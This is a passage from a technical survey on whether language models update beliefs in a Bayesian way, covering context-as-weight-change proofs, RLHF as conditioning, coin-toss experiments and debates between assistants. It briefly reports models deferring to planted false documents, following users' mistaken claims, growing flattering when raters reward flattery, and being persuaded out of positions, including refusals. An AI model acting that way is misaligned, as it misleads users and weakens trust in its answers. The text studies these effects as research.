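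This is good evidence that a prompt does not act on LLaMA as ordinary fine-tuning would. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the network contains a small learner, because Shen and colleagues could fine-tune only the whole model or a likely part of one layer. Searching every possible part would have taken too much computation. They also acknowledge that the claim they tested, equivalence for any pretrained model and any task, may be too strong. Their main model dates from 2023, and the question remains open for larger models.

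### A rank-one change with the same output

We can compare context with a weight change without knowing what algorithm the network runs. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, look at the point where a token's vector leaves attention and enters the feed-forward network. The vector is a without the context and a + d with it, so d is the difference the context makes. The feed-forward network first multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W, which gives Wa without the context and W(a + d) = Wa + Wd with it.

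To get the second result from the first input, we need a matrix M that supplies the missing part, so that Ma = Wd. One that works is

M = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries, which must not be zero. Multiplying M by a produces aᵀa in the numerator. This equals ‖a‖², so the two cancel and leave Wd. It follows that

(W + M)a = W(a + d)

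The later parts of the feed-forward network receive the same numbers either way. M has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of the vector Wd. It has the smallest sum of squared entries of any matrix that satisfies the equation, and it leaves the output unchanged for any input perpendicular to a.

For a numerical check, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let a = (1, 1) and d = (2, 0).

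| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Input with context, a + d | (3, 1) |
| Output with context, W(a + d) | (5, 10) |
| Wd | (2, 6) |
| ‖a‖² | 2 |
| M | rows (1, 1) and (3, 3) |
| W + M | rows (2, 3) and (6, 4) |
| Output without context, (W + M)a | (5, 10) |

A real layer also adds the vector from attention directly to its final output, bypassing W, so d reaches the output that way too. Dherin and colleagues account for this by adding d to the bias, a list of constants that the layer adds at the end. They then repeat the calculation for each layer in turn. For a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the version with altered weights and no context reproduced the original's internal results to within about a millionth.

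Many recent language models have no such bias, and they rescale vectors at several points, so the original proof does not cover them. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to such models. In Google's Gemma models, the feed-forward network multiplies its input by two matrices, and each gets its own rank-one change. A change to the scaling factors at the end absorbs the part of d that bypasses these matrices.

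Goldwaser and colleagues show that the same can be done for any layer that meets two conditions: changing its first weights can have the same effect as any change in its input, and changing its last weights can produce any change in its output. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon models meet both conditions, as do mixture-of-experts models, which have several alternative feed-forward networks in a layer. The proof would fail for a layer that ended by rescaling its output to a fixed length with no adjustable factors, but Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built that way.

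They tested the result on Gemma 3 1B with a prompt asking for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They removed the prompt, calculated new weights for each token of the reply, and compared the output with the original model's. With 32-bit numbers, every token matched. With the less precise 16-bit numbers common in practice, 87.5% matched, and a numerically more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%. The method also worked on Falcon, and on a larger Gemma model with an image in its context.

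### What the equality leaves open

The equality is exact, but it cannot show that a model learns anything from its context, or that it revises its beliefs in the right direction. Dherin and colleagues note that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. An untrained network given gibberish also behaves as if the gibberish had changed its weights.

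The equality between adding context and changing weights does not imply that a transformer carries out a learning algorithm that makes these changes when it runs, as Goldwaser and colleagues say explicitly. To calculate the altered weights, researchers must first run the original model with the context and record the results. Infinitely many other alterations would give the same output, and Goldwaser and colleagues choose rank-one changes partly because these are minimal.

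Dherin and colleagues connect their result to gradient descent. Each token added to the context changes the equivalent weights, and each change has the form of a gradient-descent update on some loss. But they acknowledge that any sequence of additions can take this form, given a suitable linear loss. A non-constant linear loss has no minimum, so descending it need not bring a learner closer to any answer. Their experiment is more informative. In a transformer trained on regression, the equivalent weight changes reduced the test error about as fast as fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two kinds of change pointed in similar directions. For linear attention with specially chosen weights, the equivalent change is exactly one gradient step on the squared error, as in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues.

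A more practical limit is that the equivalent weight change depends on the query. In the numerical example, if another token has a = (1, 0) and the context again adds d = (2, 0), the output with context is W(3, 0) = (3, 9). The altered matrix from the table gives (2, 6) instead, so this token needs a different M, with rows (2, 0) and (6, 0). In a real transformer, d usually differs between tokens too. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every later question, whereas a context corresponds to a different set for each token the model processes.

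Dherin and colleagues tried to find one fixed weight change that would approximate the context's effect on every query. They fitted it to as many as 100 queries in a one-layer regression transformer, and it worked better on new queries when they fitted it to more. It was still an approximation, and there is no guarantee that a fixed change would closely approximate the effect of a debate or a long document in a large model.

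In models with standard attention, context and weight updates are not interchangeable in practice, because updating the weights can improve predictions beyond what context alone achieves. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports a test on model families in use in 2026, which updated the weights by gradient descent while the models worked through a document. In models with standard attention, this cut the prediction loss by 5 to 20%, and the updated models predicted the text better than models that relied on attention to the full context. In hybrid models that include linear attention, the gain was under 1%. Linear attention can condense the context into a running matrix that works much like temporary weights, and the paper concludes that this matrix had already adapted the models to the text. Other differences between the model families could also have contributed to the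 smaller gain. The updated weights retrieved nothing on eight tests of knowledge and long-context recall, so the better predictions do not mean that the models had memorised the documents.

Finally, the equivalent change lasts only as long as the context does. Without the context, d is zero, so M is zero too.

### Weight training as conditioning

The comparison also runs in the other direction, because some weight training has the form of a Bayesian update. Developers often fine-tune assistants by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. If reward were all that counted, the best possible model would give the single highest-scoring text every time. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. Write π₀ for the original model's probabilities,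 π for the new ones and r(y) for the reward of answer y. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The KL divergence here measures how far the new probabilities are from the old, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. That requires r(y) − β × log[π(y)/π₀(y)] to be the same for every answer, and solving for π gives

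π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood.

Suppose the original model gives a polite answer 10% of the time and a curt one 90% of the time, and the reward is 1 for polite and 0 for curt. With β = 0.5, the reward acts like evidence with a likelihood ratio of e², or about 7.4, and the polite answer rises to 45%. With β = 0.25, the ratio is about 55 and the polite answer rises to 86%. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In practice, very rare good answers also tend to stay rare, because the model hardly ever produces one for training to reward. Fan uses this to explain why developers usually train a model on example answers first.

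The likeness is only one of form, because a coin toss is an observation of the coin, while the "evidence" in a reward is about what a developer or rater wants. If raters prefer flattery, the update will make the model more flattering. Raters also disagree with each other; in two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. Training updates the model on the assumption that its answers score well, which may or may not make its beliefs more accurate.

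Actual training may also fail to reach the result the formula gives. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), training approaches the Bayesian result only as it converges, and an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. Fan adds that popular algorithms maximise stand-ins for the objective above, so the equivalence describes what training aims for and does not guarantee that a given model gets there. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet explain how reward grows with distance from the original model during training.

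Even with these reservations, their argument weakens the link between revision and weight changes, because a developer can reach the same target without training. For example, to make an assistant that never swears, the developer can fine-tune the model, or leave its weights alone and redraw each reply until one contains no swear words. If the fine-tuning works perfectly, both methods give replies with swear words zero probability and leave the ratios among the other replies' probabilities unchanged.

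### Fixed weights without fixed beliefs

A model's beliefs can therefore change while its weights stay fixed. Its weights can also change without altering any prediction, so a weight change does not always mean a change in belief. Von Oswald and colleagues give an exact example, in which scaling one pair of matrices up and another down by the same factor leaves a layer's output unchanged. Shen and colleagues found an approximate example in GPT-J, an open language model. Its weights changed steadily over a stretch of training, but its ability to classify news from examples in context hardly changed.

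Fixed weights determine the beliefs and values a model starts each conversation with, unless software adds saved notes to the context. Whether such notes can replace retraining is a separate dispute. Someone who argues a model out of a mistake on Monday will meet the same mistake in a new conversation on Tuesday, whereas a developer who trains the mistake away changes the starting point for every user.

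## Experiments in which the correct update is known

Adding context can have the same effect as changing a model's weights, whether the resulting revision is good or bad. To judge whether a revision is the right size, researchers need tasks for which they can calculate the correct belief after each piece of evidence. They can do this with a few lines of arithmetic for coin tosses and secret codes, but not for a political debate.

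### Small networks trained on the test itself

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on tasks called Bayesian wind tunnels. Each task has an exact posterior and far too many possible cases to memorise. In one, every sequence uses a new secret one-to-one code that pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network reads the pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. A Bayesian would rule out the outputs already used and treat the rest as equally likely, so after 15 pairs each of the five remaining outputs should get 20% probability. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes, and the network trained on only 100,000 sequences.

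A transformer with 2.7 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as a small chat model has, came very close to the exact answer. On average, the KL divergence between its predictions and the posterior was about 0.001 bits, where one bit is the log loss of guessing a fair coin toss. In another task, the network had to track a hidden Markov model whose probabilities were different in every sequence, and the divergence was about 0.0002 bits. (The paper also gives total variation distances, another measure of error, of 0.027 and 0.018. Divergences this small allow at most about 0.020 and 0.007, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right as stated. The errors are small on either measure.)

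The network's architecture also matters. In a recall test with 16 pairs, transformers reached 100% accuracy while LSTMs stayed at chance. But LSTMs had outperformed transformers in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, so neither architecture is better at Bayesian updating on every task.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests a harder inference, in which the network must also work out what kind of rule produced the data. Suppose a code on 16 numbers is equally likely to be a rotation, which shifts every number by the same amount, or an arbitrary pairing. The first pair doesn't help distinguish them, because each output has a 1 in 16 chance under either kind of rule. The second pair is certain to show the same shift if the code is a rotation, but has a 1 in 15 chance of doing so if it is an arbitrary pairing. If the shift is the same, the odds of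 a rotation become 15 to 1, a probability of 94%. A third matching pair multiplies the odds by 14, which raises the probability to 99.5%.

A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this task fairly well when the tokens were always the same numbers. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, was off by 0.12 bits on average. When each sequence gave the numbers new, arbitrary names and listed their order at the start, the error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times larger also failed. Arbitrary names caused no trouble when the rule needed no arithmetic. For example, the error was only 0.01 bits for a rule that pairs the symbols, so that each symbol leads to its partner and back. A network can apparently weigh hypotheses correctly only if it has learned to work out what each one predicts.

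These results show that a transformer can compute a posterior almost exactly when its training rewards only that computation. A chat model has trained on ordinary text, where computing coin-toss posteriors exactly barely affects the average loss. Dalal and colleagues also gave their tasks to leading commercial models and found errors about 55 times larger than those of their own small network. They consider this figure rough, because they could see only the five most probable tokens and had few samples.

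### The martingale property

One test works whatever a model's prior is, so nobody can explain away a failure by choosing a prior to fit the results.

Take a coin that has shown 6 heads in 8 tosses. With a uniform prior, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 7/10. There is a 70% chance that this toss is a head, which would raise the prediction to 8/11, or 73%, and a 30% chance that it is a tail, which would lower it to 7/11, or 64%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

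0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

For a Bayesian with any prior, the average future prediction equals the present one. This is called the martingale property. Someone who expected to be more confident tomorrow, on average, would have reason to be more confident today. Passing a test for this property doesn't show that a learner is Bayesian, because a program that always answered 0.7 and ignored every coin toss would also pass.

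Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the test to models released between 2020 and 2023. They listed 50 tosses of a coin, had the model write further tosses, and repeated this many times. If the model were Bayesian, the average share of heads should be the same at every later position, because the generated tosses contain no new information about the coin. They compared any drift with the range expected for a Bayesian with a uniform prior, though after 50 tosses the choice of prior hardly affects that range.

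Over 25 imagined tosses, most models stayed within the range, but GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Over 100 tosses, the models failed more often. They did worse on other data. When the context listed numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short descriptions of patients with and without a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their example is a drug company that uses a language model halfway through a trial to generate the remaining patients and help decide whether to stop early. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, the decision depends on how many it has generated and in what order.

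The failures over long stretches are the weaker part of this evidence. As Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of going wrong at each step builds up. If a model has a 1% chance per toss of sliding into some other kind of text, it does so in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and in 63% of runs of 100. That would be a fault in generating long sequences and would not show that the model had misjudged the original 50 tosses. The failures over short stretches are harder to explain in this way. (The same test can also be applied to written reasoning, which adds text but no new observations.)

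### Poor priors and forgotten tosses

Gupta and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, that the models' updates are roughly Bayesian and most of the error comes from poor priors. The small models they tested were initially biased towards heads. Three example tosses in the context improved the predictions considerably, though even 100 did not bring them all the way to the coin's true rate.

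Examples also had far more effect than stating the coin's bias. When the prompt gave the percentage of flips that land heads, models without instruction training assigned heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, whatever the stated percentage. Models trained to follow instructions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%.

To study the updates, Gupta and colleagues gave the models 100 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian counting reacted too slowly to match the models' predictions. A version that gradually forgets was a much better match. Before each new toss, it multiplies both running counts by a number γ:

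heads ← γ × heads + 1 if the toss is a head

tails ← γ × tails + 1 if the toss is a tail

With γ = 1, nothing is forgotten. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for Mistral 7B, both instruction-trained.

Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight, but it greatly reduces the weight of the evidence. In the long run, the two counts add up to no more than 1/(1 − γ). That is about 11 tosses when γ is 0.91 and fewer than 2 when it is 0.31, so a model that behaved this way could read a thousand tosses and still hold a belief with the weight of only a handful. But the coin in this experiment did change, and someone who suspects that a coin may change is right to favour recent tosses. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model forgets earlier tosses or reasonably suspects that the coin may change.

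This kind of forgetting preserves the martingale property. After 6 heads in 8 tosses, the counts are 7 heads and 3 tails, including one imaginary head and one imaginary tail from the uniform prior, so the predicted chance of heads is 70%. A learner with γ = 0.5 halves the counts to 3.5 and 1.5 before adding the next toss. The prediction then becomes 4.5/6, or 75%, after a head and 3.5/6, or 58.3%, after a tail. The average is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 58.3% = 70%, the same as the present prediction. A model could therefore pass the drift test while forgetting nearly everything it had read.

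In another test that forgetting would affect, Falck and colleagues measured how much the share of heads varied between repeated continuations. This variation should shrink at a known rate as the model observes more tosses. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B were closer to the correct rate.

### What order effects cost

If recent tosses count for more, the order of the tosses affects the prediction. Xie et al. and Shen et al. found the same sensitivity to order with other kinds of examples.

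Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference. Their reply is that the useful question is how much it costs. Write b for the correct Bayesian prediction, q for the model's prediction after one particular order, and q̄ for the average of its predictions over all orders. Then

average of KL(b‖q) = KL(b‖q̄) + J

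J is the extra log loss from relying on a single order. It is never negative, and it is zero only if order makes no difference.

Suppose that the correct probability of heads is 70%, and a model gives 60% after seeing the evidence in one order and 80% after seeing it in another. The average of its answers is right, so the first term on the right is zero and the whole error is an order effect. The two orders add 0.031 and 0.041 bits per toss to the log loss, so J, their average, is 0.036 bits. Even a perfect predictor has a log loss of 0.88 bits per toss on this coin, so a swing of 20 percentage points increases the loss by about 4%.

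Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 zeros and ones. The total excess loss on the next symbol was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. They also checked whether the models were just repeating the observed frequency, which gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. After four symbols, the predictions, averaged over different orders of the symbols, were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequency. By 256 symbols the two answers are nearly the same, so long sequences cannot show which one the models follow.

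These losses are small, but when there is a lot of evidence, ignoring most of it adds little to log loss. A Bayesian who had seen only about 32 of the 256 symbols would also have an expected excess loss of roughly 0.020 bits, and one who had seen about 52 would have roughly 0.011 bits. A model can therefore have nearly the same log loss as a Bayesian who has seen all 256 symbols, even if its predictions are only as accurate as a small part of the evidence would allow.

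One source of the order effects is the information a transformer receives about each token's position. Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at every example in Qwen2.5 7B, without changing the text or the weights. The variation between orders fell by a factor of 21, though the predictions got slightly worse. The variation vanished in small transformers that they trained without position information. Removing position information is not a general remedy, because word order usually carries meaning. In a control task where the first example mattered more than the others, restarting the position numbers greatly increased the loss.

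How much order effects harm performance depends on the task. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples lowered the loss of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and had no clear effect on accuracy. Of the 359 questions the model still got wrong after averaging, it got 319 wrong in every order. This supports the claim that order effects often do little harm, but it does not resolve the complaint about the drug trial, where a decision may depend on one order and a low average loss would not make that decision reliable.

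### Evidence that arrives turn by turn

Because users rarely supply a hundred observations at once, Samanta and colleagues revealed 100 coin tosses one per turn, so the context contained the model's earlier replies as well as the tosses. They used coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads and compared each prediction with that of a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

The predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly, but the size of the movement was often wrong. The smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, and the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%. A Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen 75 heads in 100 tosses predicts a 74.5% chance of heads, and more tosses in the same proportion would only bring this closer to 75%. A model that predicts well above that is closer to naming the more likely side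 than to estimating the coin's rate. Delivering the tosses turn by turn instead of in one prompt explains only part of these errors. The difference between the two formats shrank as models got larger, but the larger models' predictions were still inaccurate.

In another task, the hidden fact was what type of viewer had rated a series of films. There were four types, and the model received the average rating that each type gave to each film. After up to 50 ratings by one viewer, it had to infer the viewer's type and predict a rating for another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Asking them to predict the rating on the assumption that their inferred type was correct could help, which suggests that part of the problem was using the inference once they had made it. (The Bayesian reference had an advantage, because it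 used each type's full range of ratings and the models received only averages. Some gap was to be expected.)

### Two beliefs with the same answer

Two identical predictions can rest on different amounts of evidence. After 1 head in 2 coin tosses, an observer with a uniform prior assigns heads a probability of 2/4, or 50%. After 20 heads in 40 tosses, the probability is 21/42, which is also 50%. If the next toss is a head, the first prediction rises to 3/5, or 60%, but the second rises only to 22/43, or about 51%. An experiment can distinguish the two beliefs only by adding evidence and measuring how much each prediction changes.

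Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, built their measure on this. They first give a model n old tosses, of which a share π are heads, and then m new tosses, of which a share κ are heads. By varying both shares, they can fit the equation

prediction = c + a × π + S × κ

Here a measures how strongly the prediction still depends on the old tosses, S measures how strongly it depends on the new ones, and c is a constant. The weight of the old belief, in units of new tosses, is

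w = m × a / S

For a Bayesian, this gives exactly the number of old tosses. With a uniform prior, the prediction after all the tosses is

(1 + nπ + mκ) / (2 + n + m)

so a is n/(2 + n + m) and S is m/(2 + n + m). Dividing one by the other and multiplying by m leaves n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.20, which gives w = 64. If a model had a = 0.5 and S = 0.4 instead, w would be 20, and the 64 old tosses would count for only 20 new ones.

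The ratio w stays the same if a model squeezes all its probabilities towards 50%, because a and S shrink by the same factor. A poor prior also cannot explain a wrong weight, because a Bayesian with a stronger or lopsided prior would still have w = n. The prior changes only the constant and the shared denominator.

### A record and a summary of the same tosses

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They presented 64 coin tosses either as a record listing every outcome in order or as a summary giving only the number of heads and tails. For a Bayesian who takes the coin's bias to be fixed, the two formats provide the same evidence. They then added 16 new tosses and asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable a head was on the next one. These two questions also have the same Bayesian answer, apart from scale. The models had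 to reply without writing out any reasoning.

The table shows what the 64 tosses were worth. The correct value is 64 in every cell.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
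| Qwen3 32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

(A dash means that the model too rarely gave a readable answer. The 25 for Llama is unreliable, because its answer to that question hardly depended on the record at all.)

The models gave 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when they were presented as a record, and between 9 and 151 when they were presented as a summary. The errors did not shrink with model size. The weights were wrong by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. No constant correction would fix them, since a summary counted for more than its record in some models and for less in others. In Qwen3.5 397B, the same stated counts had the weight of 9 tosses under one question and 25 under the other.

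Li and colleagues also made a more direct comparison, without fitting an equation. They paired records and summaries for which a model gave probabilities of heads within two percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. A Bayesian's answer would be about 10 points higher after 16 added tosses with 75% heads than after 16 with 25% heads. Qwen3 32B's answers differed by close to that amount with both the record and the summary. In four of the other five models compared, the answer moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far with the summary as with the record. In Qwen3.8 27B, it moved 2.5 times as far with the record as with the summary.

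The format of the new evidence also affected how much it influenced the model. When the 16 new tosses were on their own line, they influenced the model's prediction of the next outcome more than they should have. When they continued the line of old tosses, they had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's prediction and almost none on Qwen3 8B's. Giving the new tosses as a count moved a model's estimate about twice as far as listing them one by one.

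Llama 3.1 8B also weighed a source's report of the coin's probability of heads differently depending on the question that followed. When asked about the next 100 tosses, it did not revise the reported figure at all after 16 contrary tosses. When asked about the next toss, it gave the report as much weight as 54 tosses. A Bayesian might trust or distrust the source, but the degree of trust should not depend on which question follows.

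### Writing out the counts

Li and colleagues suggest that these models don't keep a count of the evidence behind a belief. Each time a model answers, it attends to the text again and derives its answer from it, so the weight it gives the evidence depends on that rereading. A summary of the coin flips states the total, 64, but a quick answer may use only the proportion of heads.

They tested part of this explanation on Llama 3.1 8B. After the model had processed a record of 64 tosses, they blocked all later text from attending to the first 48. The model had processed the remaining 16 while attending to the earlier ones, so those 16 could in principle still have carried information about the first 48. But the record's influence on the prediction fell to 34% of its former value, and its weight fell to 29%. The earlier tosses evidently affected the prediction mainly when later text could attend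 to them directly.

If this is right, putting the total into the context should restore the weight. When Qwen3 32B, Qwen3.8 27B and Qwen3.5 122B reasoned in writing before they answered, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses, whether they came as a record or as a summary. This procedure was correct, but if a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total.

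The study also includes three commercial models from 2026. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of its record. Claude's reasoning cannot be switched off, and outsiders could not tell for any of the three models whether the weight came from the answer itself or from computation before it. The results still show that not every model makes the same errors as the open models.

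The details warrant caution. Before testing the larger local models, Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones. The predictions about what sets the weight held in five of six cases, but those about the form this would take held in only three of the eight cases the researchers could check. All the evidence also concerns the rate of a single coin. Whether the same happens with memory summaries, which replace long records in deployed systems, would need to be tested on those systems.

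### Which results really conflict

Several of the disagreements arise because the experiments measured different things. Gupta and colleagues found that models largely ignored a stated bias, judging by the probability of the next word in a sequence of tosses. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes stuck to a stated bias, judging by the number a model gave when asked for an estimate. Li and colleagues measured both in Llama 3.1 8B. When the stated rate rose by 10 percentage points, the estimate rose by 9.9 points and the next-outcome probability by 0.1. When the rate was instead given as a record of 64 tosses, the same rise moved the next-outcome probability by 7.4 points and the estimate by 0.2. The two measures therefore do not reveal a single belief about the coin in this model, at least when it does not reason first.

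The two studies also tested different things. Falck and colleagues had models generate long sequences and looked for drift, while Gupta and colleagues supplied every toss and looked at the next prediction. A model can predict the next toss well and still drift when it generates a long sequence, and a model that forgets earlier data can still pass the drift test.

The two studies conflict on the cause of the errors. Gupta and colleagues argue that poor priors are mainly to blame. If so, the weights that Li and colleagues measured should have been close to 64, because a prior does not affect them, but most were far from it. Both groups tested the same instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. Gupta and colleagues fitted it with a discount factor of γ = 0.47, which would reduce the influence of old tosses to less than one part in 100,000 after 16 new ones. Li and colleagues found that an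 old record of 64 tosses was still worth 17 at that point. The layout seems to account for much of the difference, because when Li and colleagues wrote the tosses as a running sentence, as Gupta and colleagues had, the last fifty tosses again had far more influence than the first fifty. But no prior over coins would produce a discount that changes with the layout, so this is a fault in the updating itself.

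Prompt layout may also explain why Qwen2.5 7B and 14B look nearly Bayesian in one study and not in another. Chlon and colleagues gave them bare strings of zeros and ones, which are closer than a conversation to the continuous text on which these models first trained. Samanta and colleagues tested seven models, including these two, using a conversation with multiple-choice questions, which is closer to how people use them. They found that the models did not reliably follow the Bayesian reference.

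## Experiments that set context against trained facts and opinions

In the coin-toss experiments, nearly all the evidence was in the context, because training teaches a model nothing about a particular coin. But training does teach a model that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and it leaves most chat models with recognisable leanings on gun control and abortion. When the context contradicts a trained fact or opinion, researchers can't calculate the correct posterior, because they don't know how much evidence the model absorbed in training or how much it should trust the new text. They can still measure how often the model follows the context, and check whether it does so more often when it should.

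### Documents and claims against stored facts

Lists of examples with reversed labels, like the film reviews that illustrated the mixture theory, are an early test of this kind. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) showed that small models kept answering by the ordinary meaning of the labels, while the largest models of the time followed the reversal. The larger models presumably understood the word "positive" better, so a weak prior is unlikely to explain why they followed the reversal. They were better at picking up the rule that the examples implied.

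In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested six leading models, including GPT-4o, with ClashEval, a set of more than 1,200 factual questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. They supplied documents in which they had changed the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes grossly. The models replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. This happened less often when the changed answer was far from the truth, and more often when a model's confidence in its original answer was low.

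Bayesian updating would produce both patterns. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to its own answer and 20% to the document's, and documents of this kind are right nine times in ten. Reading the document multiplies the odds of the document's answer by 9, from 1:4 to 9:4, which raises its probability to 69%. If the model had been 99% sure of its own answer, the same evidence would raise the document's answer to only 8%. A rate above 60% is therefore not obviously too high. Someone who half remembers a dose is usually right to trust a reference text, and nothing available to the models indicated that these texts were deliberately wrong.

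A user's bare assertion is normally weaker evidence than a document. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters questions about world facts, along with a user's stated belief worded in 17 different ways. Larger models tended to follow the user less than smaller ones, and instruction-trained models less than models without that training. Some wordings persuaded the models more consistently than others. That could be reasonable when the user explains how they know, but a change of tone adds no evidence.

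The larger models followed reversed labels more and mistaken users less. These results are compatible if a list of examples defines the task and a user's remark is a claim about the world. A list of film reviews with reversed labels isn't factually wrong, because whoever writes it can use the labels as they like. Larger models may be better at telling the two situations apart.

Repeating a claim should change a model's belief very little. If a model treated each repetition as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, ten repetitions would multiply the odds by 59,049, and enough of them would overturn any belief short of certainty. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues held a question fixed and repeated the same assertion. Their analysis shows that the shift in a model's predictions stays bounded as the repetitions increase. So models do not appear to treat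 every repetition as new evidence, although a bounded shift can still be larger than one assertion justifies.

### How a sentence raises its own probability

Context can also make an answer more probable without giving any evidence for it. If "Paris is part of France" appears before a question about which country Tokyo is in, the probability of "France" rises sharply. Niu and colleagues described this in 2025 and named it contextual entrainment. Any token that has appeared in the context tends to become more probable, even if it is unrelated to the question.

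Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the finding to whole sentences in 26 open models. They took a sentence c, placed it before a question q, and measured how much more probable c became as an answer:

average over the tokens of c of [log p(tokenᵢ | c, q, earlier tokens) − log p(tokenᵢ | q, earlier tokens)]

The average keeps long and short sentences comparable, because changes in each token's probability multiply across a sentence. If each token of a six-token sentence became 7.4 times as probable, the whole sentence would become about 160,000 times as probable.

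The context sentence was sometimes true but irrelevant, like the one about Paris, and sometimes relevant but false, such as "Tokyo is part of France". In both cases, an answer that appeared in the context sentence became more probable. The same happened with opinions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. For example, a statement about preferring neighbours who share one's language and customs preceded a question about the importance of family. The effect was smaller in larger models, although the context had more influence on answers it did not contain. Liu and Chu traced the copying to a small share of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In the models where they looked for these heads, switching off 2 to 4% of all heads greatly reduced the effect without harming performance on the tasks.

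Such a rise is poor evidence that the model's belief changed. The sentence about Paris is true, the model presumably already accepted it, and it has no bearing on Tokyo. A model that had come to believe that Tokyo is in France should also answer related questions differently, such as which currency people use there or how long the flight from London takes. Copying raises the probability of a particular string and need not change those answers. Anyone who measures belief by the probability of a phrase therefore has to make sure that the context did not already contain the phrase or much of it. Some of the apparent deference in small models may also be copying, since both decline as models get larger.

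### Ten rounds of argument

Longer contexts give a model more than a phrase to copy. Geng and colleagues studied their effect by comparing a model's answers before and after a task that filled the context. They recorded which of two statements the model chose, its rating on a scale from 0 to 100, and an action it took.

For the debates, Geng and colleagues paired assistants from different model families and chose questions on which the two disagreed. Half were requests that one model answered and the other refused as unsafe, and half were moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let street artists perform with loudspeakers when the permit for amplified sound is delayed by a backlog. In some runs, both assistants argued freely. In others, one had to persuade the other using a set technique, such as giving facts or telling stories that invite empathy.

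GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of the free debates. The rate was 72.7% against an opponent that relied on facts, and at least 60% with every technique. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 15 to 29% of cases, depending on the technique. Stated positions changed early in the conversation, while actions kept changing as it grew longer.

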